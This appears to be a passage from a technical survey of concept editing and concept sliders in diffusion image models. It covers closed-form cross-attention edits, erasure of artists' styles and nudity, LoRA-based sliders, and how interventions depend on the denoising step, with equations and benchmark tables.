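W = W₀ + (v* − W₀c)cᵀ / (‖c‖² + λ).

This is also a rank-one change, but its direction is c itself, without the GAN method's correction C⁻¹. The output for another word x changes in proportion to the dot product of c and x. Since words with related meanings often have similar embeddings, an edit that turns dogs green is likely to affect cats as well.

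The text embeddings don't depend on the image or the noise level, so an edited matrix returns the same result for a word at every denoising step. Researchers can stop replaying attention maps partway through generation, but a permanent change to these weights acts at every step. The change also affects the guidance pass that runs without the prompt, to the extent that the empty prompt's embeddings overlap with the embedding targeted by the edit.

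### Choosing what to preserve

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the general penalty with a list of concepts to protect. For a set E of edited embeddings and a set P of preserved ones, their method, UCE, minimises

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖².

The derivative is zero when

W(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ,

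so the new matrix is

W = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together span the whole embedding space. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues also preserve one vector along each axis of that space. If the list P contains only these vectors, scaled appropriately, UCE reduces to TIME.

The target output determines the kind of edit. To erase an artist's style, the researchers map the artist's name to the output for "art". To suppress nudity, they map the word "nudity" to the output for an empty prompt.

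A small example shows where side effects come from. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that every embedding initially returns itself. The edit should send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and preserve (0.6, 0.8). The two sums in the formula are

Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ = [0.36, 0.48; 1.48, 0.64],

Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64],

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second gives

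W = [0, 0.75; 1, 0.25].

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, as required. But it also moves a third concept, which was on neither list, from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). Because (0, 1) equals 1.25 times the preserved vector minus 0.75 times the edited one, the two requirements determine its output.

At λ = 0.1 and without a list, TIME would leave (0, 1) unchanged, because it is at right angles to the edited vector, but would move (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.05, 1.35). Protecting (0.6, 0.8) shifts the damage to (0, 1), which is not on the list. Adding the axis vectors with a weight of 0.1 reduces the damage, but (0, 1) still moves to about (0.56, 0.44). Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid this conflict, but it still arises when the lists are long or the concepts similar.

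### How far the edits spread

Orgad and colleagues measured these effects with 104 edits. For the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, puppies and bulldogs should also turn green, while cats and foxes should not. CLIP decided whether each image looked more like the source or the destination text:

| Percentage of images as desired | Unedited model | After TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 10.5 | 88.1 |
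| Related prompts that should change | 12.3 | 69.0 |
| Neighbouring prompts that should not change | 90.1 | 68.3 |

The edits usually worked, but the error rate on neighbouring prompts tripled, from about 10 to 32 percent. This increase did not show up in overall image quality, measured by FID on COCO captions, because most of those captions have nothing to do with the edited concept. The FID even improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10.

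Explicitly preserving some concepts while editing others helps. Gandikota and colleagues edited 35 professions so that the model would show women and men equally often. On a scale where 0 is perfect balance, the imbalance was 0.67 in the original model, 0.44 with TIME, 0.31 with TIME plus a preservation list, and 0.22 with their full method, which adjusts each profession repeatedly and adds it to the preserved list once it is balanced. But on the ten object classes from the ConceptPrune tests, UCE reduced a classifier's average accuracy on the erased class from 78.2 to 2.6 percent without any preserved concepts, and accuracy on the other classes did not fall.

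Erasing many concepts at once is harder. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved all the others, then generated images from COCO captions. CLIP similarity compares each image with its caption, and LPIPS compares it with the original model's image:

| Artists erased | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
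| 100 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

The model still works well after erasing 100 artists, though its images change noticeably. By 500, it has broken down. Erasing more artists also meant preserving fewer, so which change caused the collapse can't be determined from the table.

A test by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *MACE* suggests that the preservation list matters a great deal. They also used UCE to erase 100 artists but preserved only 100 others, and the FID rose to 77.7.

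Lu and colleagues also found that the text encoder spreads a word's meaning over the rest of the prompt, so erasing the word alone is not enough. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. Their method for erasing many concepts therefore starts with a closed-form edit that targets the surrounding words. After the edit, the other words in "a photo of an airplane" should produce the same outputs as they would if the prompt named the sky instead.

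Next, they train a separate adapter, a small low-rank addition to the weights, for each concept. Training reduces the attention that the concept's word receives inside the object's segmented outline. A second closed-form calculation then merges the adapters into a single set of weights. Lu and colleagues tested variants of this procedure by erasing 100 celebrities and measuring how often a face detector recognised them and 100 others:

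| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| Edit of surrounding words only | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| Plus adapters, averaged | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| Plus adapters, merged in closed form | 18.7 | 61.8 |
| The same, trained mainly on late steps | 4.3 | 84.6 |

Emphasizing the late, low-noise steps in training makes a large difference. Lu and colleagues argue that the early steps form a general face that could become any of several people named Paul, so training on those steps to change one Paul damages the others. The emphasis on late steps affects which change the adapter learns, but the finished weights still apply that change at every step.

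### Finding the layers to edit

TIME and UCE edit every cross-attention layer. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tried to find the few layers that matter. Earlier work had used causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt and restores the activations of one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the original image. Tracing revealed a single decisive location in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but Basu and colleagues found no such location in SDXL or in DeepFloyd, another text-to-image model.

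An alternative method, LocoGen, gives different layers different prompts. Most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent ones receive "a house in the style of a painting". If the result no longer looks like a Van Gogh, those few layers control the style. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, layers 8 and 9 controlled style, and layers 6 and 7 controlled both objects and facts, such as who is president of the United States. In SDXL, three to five of the 70 layers were enough. Five people compared 132 pairs of images and confirmed the expected change in 92.6 percent of their judgements.

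Basu and colleagues then edited only the located layers with a formula like TIME's, a method they called LocoEdit. It removed styles and objects and updated facts in several versions of Stable Diffusion, although its effect on style was smaller in 2.1 and SDXL. They report that it works better than editing all the layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they could also weaken a style by switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 outputs of the key and value matrices in these layers, but image quality fell as they switched off more.

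Finding the layers that control a concept does not guarantee that the concept can be edited there. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found such layers, which varied between prompts, but closed-form edits to them with LocoEdit were ineffective. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder. LocoEdit changes the output for the last word of the subject, which carries most of the relevant information in Stable Diffusion. In DeepFloyd's encoder, each word's representation can include information from every other word, so later words still carry the concept after the edit.

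In the text encoder, too, edits can work outside the layer that tracing identifies. Basu and colleagues report that tracing in early versions of Stable Diffusion points to the encoder's first layer. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared all possible ranges of layers for making 100 edits at once, and got the best balance of success and side effects by editing the first 11 of the encoder's 12 layers together. To erase artists' styles, they edited only layers 7 to 10 (counting from 0), and the erasures still succeeded. Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to bring an image back, but an edit only has to change that information somewhere on its way to the image. Making 100 edits may also take more capacity than one layer has.

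Xiong and colleagues' method erased 1,000 artists' styles with hardly any loss of general image quality, whereas UCE had broken down by 500. For each concept, it first searches for a new value that makes both the text embedding and the denoiser's noise estimates match those of the destination concept. Xiong and colleagues attribute their advantage to UCE not taking the diffusion process into account. But in their own ablation, leaving out the noise estimates lowered the success score for 100 edits only from 0.533 to 0.513, which gives this explanation little support. The advantage may come more from editing a different part of the model and from using a large collection of captions to estimate what to preserve.

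### Larger and newer models

Closed-form edits lose much of their effect in larger models. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, used UCE to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, and CLIP still recognised the style in 86 percent of the images. They attribute the failure to the size of the key and value matrices, which have 340 million parameters in SDXL compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their remedy, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to UCE's objective. At each iteration it takes a small step towards the objective's minimum, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount α and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that:

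w → sign(w) · max(|w| − α, 0).

If α is 0.1, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. After 1,000 iterations, which take less than two minutes, 80 to 90 percent of the cross-attention weights are zero. Setting this many weights to zero makes the matrices sparse, but it also means that most of the original weights have changed.

SPACE reduced recognition of Van Gogh to 72 percent and cut the number of SDXL images containing nudity from 61 to 16, compared with 37 for UCE. But erasing Van Gogh also reduced recognition of Picasso from 100 to 58 percent, lower than for Van Gogh himself. Running the same iterations without the sparsity penalty did not erase Van Gogh effectively, so sparsity is necessary for the result. But some of the effect may come from general damage to the cross-attention layers. Making the weights equally sparse without targeting a concept would show how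 much.

Because Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 use joint attention, a word's representation after the first block depends on the noisy image and the denoising step. This violates another assumption behind these edits, that a single text embedding can serve as the key throughout the network.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) edits these models at an earlier point, in the small layer that passes the text encoder's output to the image network. It replaces this layer with a transcoder and redirects the sparse features that are active on the unwanted concept's words. The researchers train the transcoder on prompts alone, without generating images. On FLUX.1[dev], the method removed styles with accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than competing methods and better preserved other styles and objects.

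Kumar and colleagues stress that repeated closed-form edits accumulate and distort a model, while their method can remove concepts one after another. They also call the change persistent, because a user can't simply detach the transcoder as they could an added autoencoder. However, anyone who still has the original weights can restore the old layer.

### What the edit leaves in place

A text-based edit changes what a word retrieves but leaves most of the image-generating network unchanged. Mapping "Van Gogh" to the output for "art" disconnects the name from the style but may not remove the model's ability to produce that style. For example, in tests by Lu and colleagues, UCE reduced recognition of erased objects to 13.5 percent when the prompt used the object's usual name, but only to 23.2 percent when it used a synonym. Xiong and colleagues erased "Vincent van Gogh" and found that their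 model could still reproduce *The Starry Night* until they also erased the painting's title. Separate causal tests are needed to determine whether other inputs can recover an erased concept.

Orgad and colleagues designed TIME to change a model's assumptions, not to teach it new visual concepts. The edit for blue roses, for example, works because the model can already draw them. TIME's success correlated at 0.73 with how well the unedited model handled the explicit destination prompt.

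The GAN edits probably left much visual knowledge in place as well, since the later layers that draw domes did not change. Their advantage is that the key describes a visual context, so a rule about the tops of towers applies wherever the generator produces a tower, without anyone naming it. Similarly, the kitchen edit changed how windows affect the appearance of tables. An edit to the word "roses" can't be expected to apply as generally. If a model draws roses because the prompt mentions a wedding bouquet, the roses may well stay red.

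A similar edit is conceivable in diffusion models, which also have convolutional or feed-forward layers whose inputs describe visual context. But the activations at the top of a tower change as noise is removed, so a key collected at one step may not match the same tower at another. The text embedding avoids this problem because it stays the same throughout generation.

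## What does a concept slider control?

A concept slider changes the model's weights, and the user sets the strength of the change for each image. TIME and UCE also change the weights, but they replace what a word retrieves in every image. A slider can change layers beyond those that use the prompt, so it can respond to what is in the picture. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced the method for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL, with sliders for attributes such as age, weather and artistic style.

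### A small addition to each layer

A slider is a low-rank adapter, a technique that *LoRA* (2021) introduced for fine-tuning large language models cheaply. The layer's original matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two narrow matrices, A and B. The layer then uses

W = W₀ + α · BA,

where α is the position of the slider. At α = 0 the model is exactly the original one.

A common layer size in Stable Diffusion's U-Net is 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs. At that size, W₀ has 1,280 × 1,280 = 1,638,400 weights. At rank 4, A has four rows of 1,280 numbers and B has four columns of 1,280, for a total of 10,240, about 0.6 percent of the number in W₀.

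For an input x, the adapter adds αB(Ax) to the output. Ax contains four numbers, one for each row of A, and each number scales a corresponding direction in the output, given by a column of B. At rank one, this is the same kind of change as the GAN edit that turned domes into trees. Unlike a fixed shift at the bottleneck, which adds the same vector to every image, an adapter adds a lot where the input matches the rows of A and nothing where Ax is zero.

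### Training with opposite prompts

Suppose the slider should make people older. Let c be the prompt "person", c₊ "old person" and c₋ "young person". Gandikota and colleagues want the new model to favour images X that look old rather than young:

P*(X | c) ∝ P(X | c) · (P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X))^η,

where η sets how strongly. By Bayes' rule, P(c₊ | X) is proportional to P(X | c₊)/P(X), and P(X) cancels in the ratio. A denoiser's noise estimate is, up to a factor that depends on the noise level, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. Taking logarithms and gradients therefore gives a target for the noise estimate:

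ε* = ε̂(x, c) + η · [ε̂(x, c₊) − ε̂(x, c₋)].

The frozen model computes all three terms on the right. Training adjusts A and B until the model with the adapter, given only the prompt "person", produces ε*. Training needs no photographs because the model also generates the noisy images x, starting from pure noise and denoising part of the way with the prompt c.

The difference in the brackets may contain more than age. Suppose the model tends to draw old people as men, so that "old person" minus "young person" comes to 2 units of age and 0.6 units of maleness. The slider would learn both. "Old woman" minus "young woman" might come to 2 units of age and none of maleness, because both prompts fix the gender. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a term p from a list of attributes to protect, such as the names of races, to both prompts and sum the differences:

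ε* = ε̂(x, c) + η · Σₚ [ε̂(x, (c₊, p)) − ε̂(x, (c₋, p))].

This keeps protected attributes out of the target, but it doesn't penalise other changes, and it can only help with attributes that someone has listed.

### Training with image pairs

Some changes are hard to put into words, such as a slightly different eyebrow shape. For these, Gandikota and colleagues use pairs of images, with x^A before the change and x^B after it. They add noise ε to both and train one adapter with opposite signs:

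‖ε̂₋(x^A + noise) − ε‖² + ‖ε̂₊(x^B + noise) − ε‖².

Here ε̂₋ and ε̂₊ are the estimates with the adapter at a negative and a positive strength. If both images show blond hair, an adapter that adds blondness improves the second term but worsens the first by about as much. The adapter can consistently improve both terms only by learning the difference between the images.

A slider trained on pairs of images with small and large eyes enlarged the average eye area to 2.75 times its original size, with an LPIPS distance of 0.06 from the original image. Two customisation methods that learn a concept from a set of images, without contrasting pairs, enlarged the eyes less and changed the image more, with LPIPS distances above 0.2. They also learned incidental features of the training images, such as blue eyes.

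### From a StyleGAN channel to a diffusion model

The pairs can come from any source, including a GAN. StyleGAN generators have a style parameter for each channel, which scales that channel over the whole image. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found many single parameters that each control one local visual attribute, with fewer side effects than directions in StyleGAN2's other latent spaces. Because each parameter belongs to one channel, it is close to a unit in GAN dissection.

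Gandikota and colleagues applied this search to a StyleGAN3 model trained on portrait photographs and chose three channels. Channel 77 changes the cheekbones, channel 646 the width of the left side of the face, and channel 847 the distance between the eyes. For each channel, they generated faces, rescaled the channel, and trained a slider for Stable Diffusion on the resulting image pairs. The sliders made similar changes to faces that Stable Diffusion generated.

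The evidence for this transfer is example images, without measurements. The transfer reproduces the channel's visible effect, but the diffusion model never receives StyleGAN's weights or activations. A control that was one number in the GAN becomes a small change spread over many layers. The procedure doesn't require the diffusion model to have a cheekbone channel of its own.

Dalva, Yesiltepe and Yanardag (2024), in *Learn Once, Edit Anywhere*, transfer StyleGAN2 edits without changing any weights. From up to 1,000 image pairs, they learn one vector d that takes the place of a prompt embedding. At each step they add

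λ · [ε̂(x, d) − ε̂(x, no prompt)]

to the guided noise estimate, with λ as the slider. On 200 edits of faces, their results stayed closer to the original than those of Concept Sliders, with an LPIPS distance of 0.030 against 0.121. Forty people saw much less difference, rating the two methods 3.36 and 3.25 out of 5.

The transferred directions still have side effects. The smiling direction raised a CLIP classifier's score for smiling by 41.2 percentage points but also lowered its score for "Asian" by 20.4. Dalva and colleagues acknowledge that a direction can't isolate an attribute better than the pairs it comes from.

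### Switching the adapter on late

A slider can change the composition along with the attribute if the adapter is on from the first step, because the early steps settle the layout. Gandikota and colleagues therefore keep α at zero for the first steps and then switch the adapter on. They tested different switching points on 2,500 images with the same slider strength. Switching later preserved more of the original image but weakened the edit. Keeping the adapter off for roughly the first 15 to 25 percent of the noise schedule gave the best compromise and also allowed larger values of α before the image lost coherence.

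Dalva and colleagues, by contrast, found that applying their prompt vector from the beginning gave moderate edits that preserved the person's identity, while starting after about 60 percent of the schedule gave stronger edits but made the person less recognisable. The best starting point seems to depend on how a method intervenes, so a rule found for adapters may not hold for other kinds of slider.

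### Wanted and unwanted changes

Gandikota and colleagues compared their sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt and with a simpler baseline, which adds guidance from a second prompt such as "old person" partway through generation. In the table, the first number is the gain in CLIP similarity to a description of the edit. The number in brackets is the LPIPS distance from the original image, which should be low:

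| Attribute | Prompt-to-Prompt | Second prompt | Concept slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 (0.15) | 3.14 (0.13) | 3.93 (0.06) |
| Hair | 3.45 (0.15) | 5.14 (0.15) | 5.59 (0.10) |
| Sky | 0.43 (0.15) | 1.55 (0.14) | 1.56 (0.13) |
| Rust | 7.67 (0.25) | 6.67 (0.18) | 7.60 (0.09) |

The sliders mostly matched or exceeded the other methods while changing less of the picture, although for the sky they barely improved on the second prompt. The age edit changed a person's apparent race or gender in 10 percent of images with the slider, 33 percent with Prompt-to-Prompt and 38 percent with the second prompt. This measures unwanted changes more directly than LPIPS, which also counts the changes an edit is supposed to make. Without the list of protected attributes, the slider's rate was 36 percent, so the list accounts for most of the advantage. With the list but without the low-rank constraint,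 the rate was 19 percent.

One image in ten is still a lot for some uses. *VIBE* (2026), an instruction-based image editor, was trained partly on image pairs made with Concept Sliders. Its developers had to filter out pairs in which the person's gender changed, or in which a slider for an attribute other than age changed the person's estimated age by more than three years.

In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) measured the effects of sliders directly from pixels instead of using CLIP. They tested sliders for brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint on SDXL, and divided each change by how much that property naturally varies among ordinary images. Selectivity is the average intended change divided by the average of the largest change in any other property. Concept Sliders scored 0.76, so the largest side effect was, on average, bigger than the intended change. This result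 may not apply to attributes like age, since brightness and contrast depend on the same pixels and are hard to separate.

Chen and colleagues' own sliders scored 2.59. They use the same kind of adapter, but the training loss targets a set change in one measured property and zero change in the others. In a test on FLUX.1[dev], Chen and colleagues kept the adapter, data and training time the same and changed only the objective. The light moved steadily from one side of the scene to the other in 9.6 percent of the sliders' sweeps with a text-based target and in 99.8 percent with the measured target. The poor control with text therefore came from the training signal, not the adapter or the model.

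### Using several sliders at once

To combine sliders, a user adds their matrices:

W = W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂ + …

Gandikota and colleagues show examples with up to 50 sliders active and report that image quality did not decline. This does not establish that the sliders work independently, because an image can look good even if one slider has partly cancelled another.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their five sliders work independently. When they moved two sliders at once, both properties changed in the requested direction in 96.7 percent of images. When they moved three, all three properties did so in 86.1 percent. They then applied a stricter test that also required each change to be about the right size, the other properties to stay nearly constant, and the image to stay similar to the original. Only 45.2 percent of two-slider edits and 15.1 percent of three-slider edits passed. Interference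 therefore grows quickly with each added slider, even when the sliders were learned together in one training run.

### Finding sliders without naming them

A user has to know what to ask for before training a concept slider. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and let the variation among the generated images determine the sliders:

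1. Generate about 5,000 images from different starting noises, and record the clean prediction at each step.
2. Compute CLIP embeddings of these predictions and find their principal components.
3. For each component vᵢ, train a rank-one adapter that moves the CLIP embedding of the image in that direction. The loss is 1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ), where Δφᵢ is the change the adapter causes in the embedding.

Most of the experiments use a version of SDXL distilled to four steps. With this model, the method finds 64 sliders in under two hours on one graphics card. A language model then names the sliders from example images. To test coverage, the researchers compared the resulting art styles with images for 4,388 artists' names that users had collected by hand. By FID, ten discovered sliders matched this collection as well as 64 concept sliders trained on prompts from a language model. Sliders found for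 "person" also had recognisable effects on dogs.

*SliderSpace* also computes principal components, as Haas and colleagues did at the bottleneck, but it computes them from CLIP's representations of the finished images. When FaceNet, a face-recognition network, replaces CLIP, the method finds finer facial attributes. The sliders therefore depend on the encoder as well as the generator, so they can't be treated as a list of the generator's own concepts.

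### Sliders without training

Since the frozen model can compute the target ε*, an adapter isn't strictly necessary. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) computes the target during generation. After the first 15 of 50 steps, it runs the model with the neutral, positive and negative prompts and adds the scaled difference to the neutral estimate. An image takes 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, but each concept no longer needs a 22-minute training run. The method depends only on noise estimates, so it also works on video and audio models. One audio slider makes a cat's meow louder.

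Ezra and colleagues also criticise the CLIP measure in the original evaluation. It averages the absolute change in similarity to the positive prompt, so a slider can score well even if the image changes abruptly at the first notch and then stays the same. They measure range (how far the concept moves between the two ends), unevenness of the steps, and LPIPS distance from the original image. On ten image concepts with Stable Diffusion v1.4, FreeSliders had a range of 2.85 and Concept Sliders 2.54, a small difference given the spread between concepts. FreeSliders had a clearly lower LPIPS distance, at 0.018 against 0.062, but slightly less even steps.

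The value of α means little by itself. Ezra and colleagues used strengths from −3 to 3 by default, while He and colleagues used strengths up to 128 in their comparison with Concept Sliders. Choosing the scale separately for each concept raised the combined score of Concept Sliders from 2.26 to 3.11 and that of FreeSliders from 3.04 to 3.56. The search requires 390 test images per concept and takes about 31 minutes, longer than training an adapter.

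### A signed direction in FLUX.1 Kontext

Moving a slider below zero should produce the opposite effect, but it often doesn't. The original sliders worked well in both directions for "expensive" and "cheap" but had little effect below zero for attributes such as glasses, whose opposite is their absence.

Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, built the sign into the training of an adapter that switches on lamps in pictures of rooms. FLUX.1 Kontext is an image-editing transformer that predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to move the noisy image, instead of the noise. They run it with the adapter at strengths +s and −s on the same input and define the adapter's direction as

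Δ = (v(+s) − v(−s)) / 2s.

If v(s) = v₀ + s·v₁ + s²·v₂ + …, the frozen model's prediction v₀ and the s² term cancel, so Δ is approximately v₁. Golenderov and colleagues wanted to remove v₀ because the unmodified model does not reliably predict how a lamp lights a room. They compute Δ for switching the lamp on and for switching it off, and penalise ‖Δ_on + Δ_off‖², which is zero when the two are exact opposites. The penalty is also zero when the adapter does nothing, so they add the ordinary training loss on about 320 image pairs.

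Even so, they train a separate adapter to switch lamps off instead of using negative strengths, because the model has to reconstruct shadows and colours that the light washed out. Both adapters did slightly better than four other systems on a weighted score they designed. But a vision-language model rated the edits that switched lamps on only 1.7 out of 5 for preserving the scene, and the adapter performed poorly on kinds of lamp missing from its training data, such as chandeliers with candle-shaped bulbs.

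### What sliders reveal about existing units

The experiments by Gandikota and colleagues support the claim that the low-rank constraint reduces side effects, but not their broader claim that low-rank training "identifies the minimal concept subspace". Gradient descent trained the adapter to produce older faces, so its success doesn't show that the model already used the same directions to represent age. The training may have created the control, as with the weight masks that made a particular cat appear.

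FreeSliders shows that the frozen model already produces the effect of a text-trained slider when someone subtracts one of its predictions from another. The adapter learns to imitate the result. A text slider for age is therefore good evidence that the model can distinguish "old" from "young" and can draw both. Gandikota and colleagues also trained a slider for hands, using only descriptions of good and bad hands. It reduced the share of SDXL images with distorted hands from 62 to 22 percent, so the model must have been able to draw better hands than it usually did. Sliders trained on image pairs don't support this conclusion, because the pairs may have taught the model something new.

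Sliders also work with adapters in different parts of the network. He and colleagues left cross-attention out of their version of Concept Sliders, SliderSpace puts its adapters in cross-attention, and Chen and colleagues used only attention layers in the second half of SDXL. Nobody has compared these placements for the same attribute, but their variety suggests that an adapter's location is weak evidence of where the model normally handles a concept.

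To test the connection by ablation, researchers could find the units whose activations an age slider changes most, switch them off in the model without the slider, and check whether prompts for old people still produce images of old people. Random units and units of similar activity would serve as controls. If switching off the slider's units impaired these images far more than switching off the controls, the slider would be using part of the model's existing mechanism. Training the same slider from several random starts would show whether it changes the same units most each time.

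Transfer between models gives some evidence already. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, trained sliders on SDXL and attached them, without further training, to four distilled versions of it. The table shows the percentage change in CLIP score:

| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (original) | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 |
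| DMD | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 |

The sliders kept most of their strength, and in several cases became stronger. An adapter adds fixed directions to specific layers, so the later layers almost certainly still respond to those directions in much the same way. Gandikota and Bau conclude that distillation preserves the model's representations of concepts. But the distilled models began as copies of SDXL, so the test shows only that the response to a slider survives further training. It doesn't show whether SDXL itself uses those directions to draw old people, and it doesn't measure side effects.

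A model trained from scratch would be a harder test, but an adapter can't be moved to one directly. Even if the layers are the same size, separately trained models generally have their units in a different order, so researchers would first have to work out which directions in the two models correspond.

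## Why does a unit's effect depend on the denoising step?

Units and sparse features have different effects at different denoising steps, for three reasons. First, the network's input image changes from noise to an almost finished picture. Second, the network also receives the step number, which alters how its layers work. Third, less of the picture can still change as generation proceeds, so an edit that could have moved a house at the start may only alter its bricks near the end. Concept sliders also depend on the step. A slider that is active from the first step can change a picture's layout, while the same slider switched on later mostly leaves the layout alone.

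### The changing input and the step number

Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, studied how diffusion transformers use their input at different noise levels. For each patch of an image, they hid most of the other patches from the network and measured how much worse it predicted the clean patch. At low noise, the most useful visible patches were those that attention selected for that image. At high noise, the nearest patches worked about as well, and sometimes better on ImageNet. The network also needed to see a larger area as the noise increased. A unit that responds to the outline of a dog in a nearly finished image can't respond to it when noise hides the outline, even though the unit's weights haven't changed.

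The step number acts on the layers more directly. In FLUX.1, as Mazur and colleagues describe it, a feed-forward layer changes the activations x at one position to

x′ = x + g ⊙ MLP(a ⊙ norm(x) + s),

where norm(x) is x rescaled to a standard mean and variance, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The model computes the scale a, the shift s and the gate g from the step number and a summary of the prompt. The scale and shift affect which neurons become active, and the gate determines how much of the layer's output counts. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to a certain output channel at two different steps. If the gate for that channel is 0.8 at the first of them and 0.1 at the second, the neuron contributes 1.6 and then 0.2. A gate can also be negative, in which case the same activation has the opposite effect.

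During ordinary generation, the noise and the step number change together, so comparing early and late steps can't separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by giving the network the same noisy image with different step numbers. But the wrong step number would create a pairing of image and step that never occurred in training, so the results would need careful interpretation.

### When the sampler commits to one outcome

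The effect of the remaining choices is easiest to see in a model that can generate only two images. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) uses an example with one dimension and two data points, −1 and 1. With the points at −m and m instead, the best possible clean prediction for a noisy value x is

D(x; σ) = m · tanh(mx/σ²),

an average of the two points that gives more weight to the nearer one. Close to the middle, this is approximately (m²/σ²) · x. If σ is larger than m, the prediction lies closer to the middle than x does, and each denoising step pulls x inwards. If σ is smaller than m, the prediction lies further out, and each step pushes x towards the nearer point. The sampler therefore starts to commit at σ = m, which is half the distance between the points. Points twice as far apart lead to commitment at twice the noise level.

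This also determines when an intervention can change the outcome. Let m be 10, and suppose an intervention adds 1 to x at a single noise level. A deterministic sampler never moves x across the middle by itself, so the intervention changes the final image only if x was between −1 and 0. The share of all images for which this is the case follows from the distribution of x:

| Noise level σ | Images that switch to the other point (%) |
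|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.01 |

At high noise, the values of x are so spread out that few lie near the middle. At low noise, they have gathered around the two points, and almost none lie between them. The same small push therefore has the most effect on which point x ends up at when σ = m, and almost none soon afterwards.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, analysed two clusters of images in many dimensions, with a sampler that adds fresh noise. They stop the sampler partway, make two copies of the noisy image and continue each with different random noise. Copies made at very high noise end in the same cluster half the time, as chance predicts, while copies made near the end always do. Biroli and colleagues call the change from one to the other speciation. In this report's notation, it happens at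 roughly

σ = √Λ,

where Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which the images differ most. For two well-separated clusters, √Λ is close to half the distance between their centres, as in the example with two points. Experiments with models trained on photographs and handwritten digits agreed with the prediction.

Real images rarely form two equal groups. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a symmetrical split is a special case, and in general a new alternative appears to one side of the existing one. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "speciation", the time when a particular image commits to a class and the time when separate alternatives first appear. The first matters more for interventions, because an alternative can exist long after a particular image has lost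 any realistic chance of reaching it.

### Settling one property after another

Most images involve many choices, some nested inside others. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, study these choices by adding noise to a finished image and denoising it again. A brown cat remains a brown cat after a little noise, may become a cat of another colour after more, and can become anything after a great deal. A critical window is a narrow range of steps in which the sampler determines one property, such as colour.

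Li and Chen prove that the result will look like a typical cat, of any colour, if the noise is strong enough to blur the differences among cats but too weak to blur the difference between cats and everything else. For simple round clusters, the lower limit on the noise grows in proportion to the largest distance between brown cats and other cats, and the upper limit, apart from a slowly varying term, in proportion to the smallest distance between cats and other images.

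Their worked example has four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. For a start at the cluster at −14,900 and an allowed error of about 0.1, their formulas give a range for σ of roughly 2,000 to 3,750, in which denoising returns either of the two clusters on the left but neither of those on the right. Under the rule of half the distance, denoising commits to a side at about σ = 15,000 and to a single cluster at about σ = 100, so the proven range is a cautious estimate of the real one.

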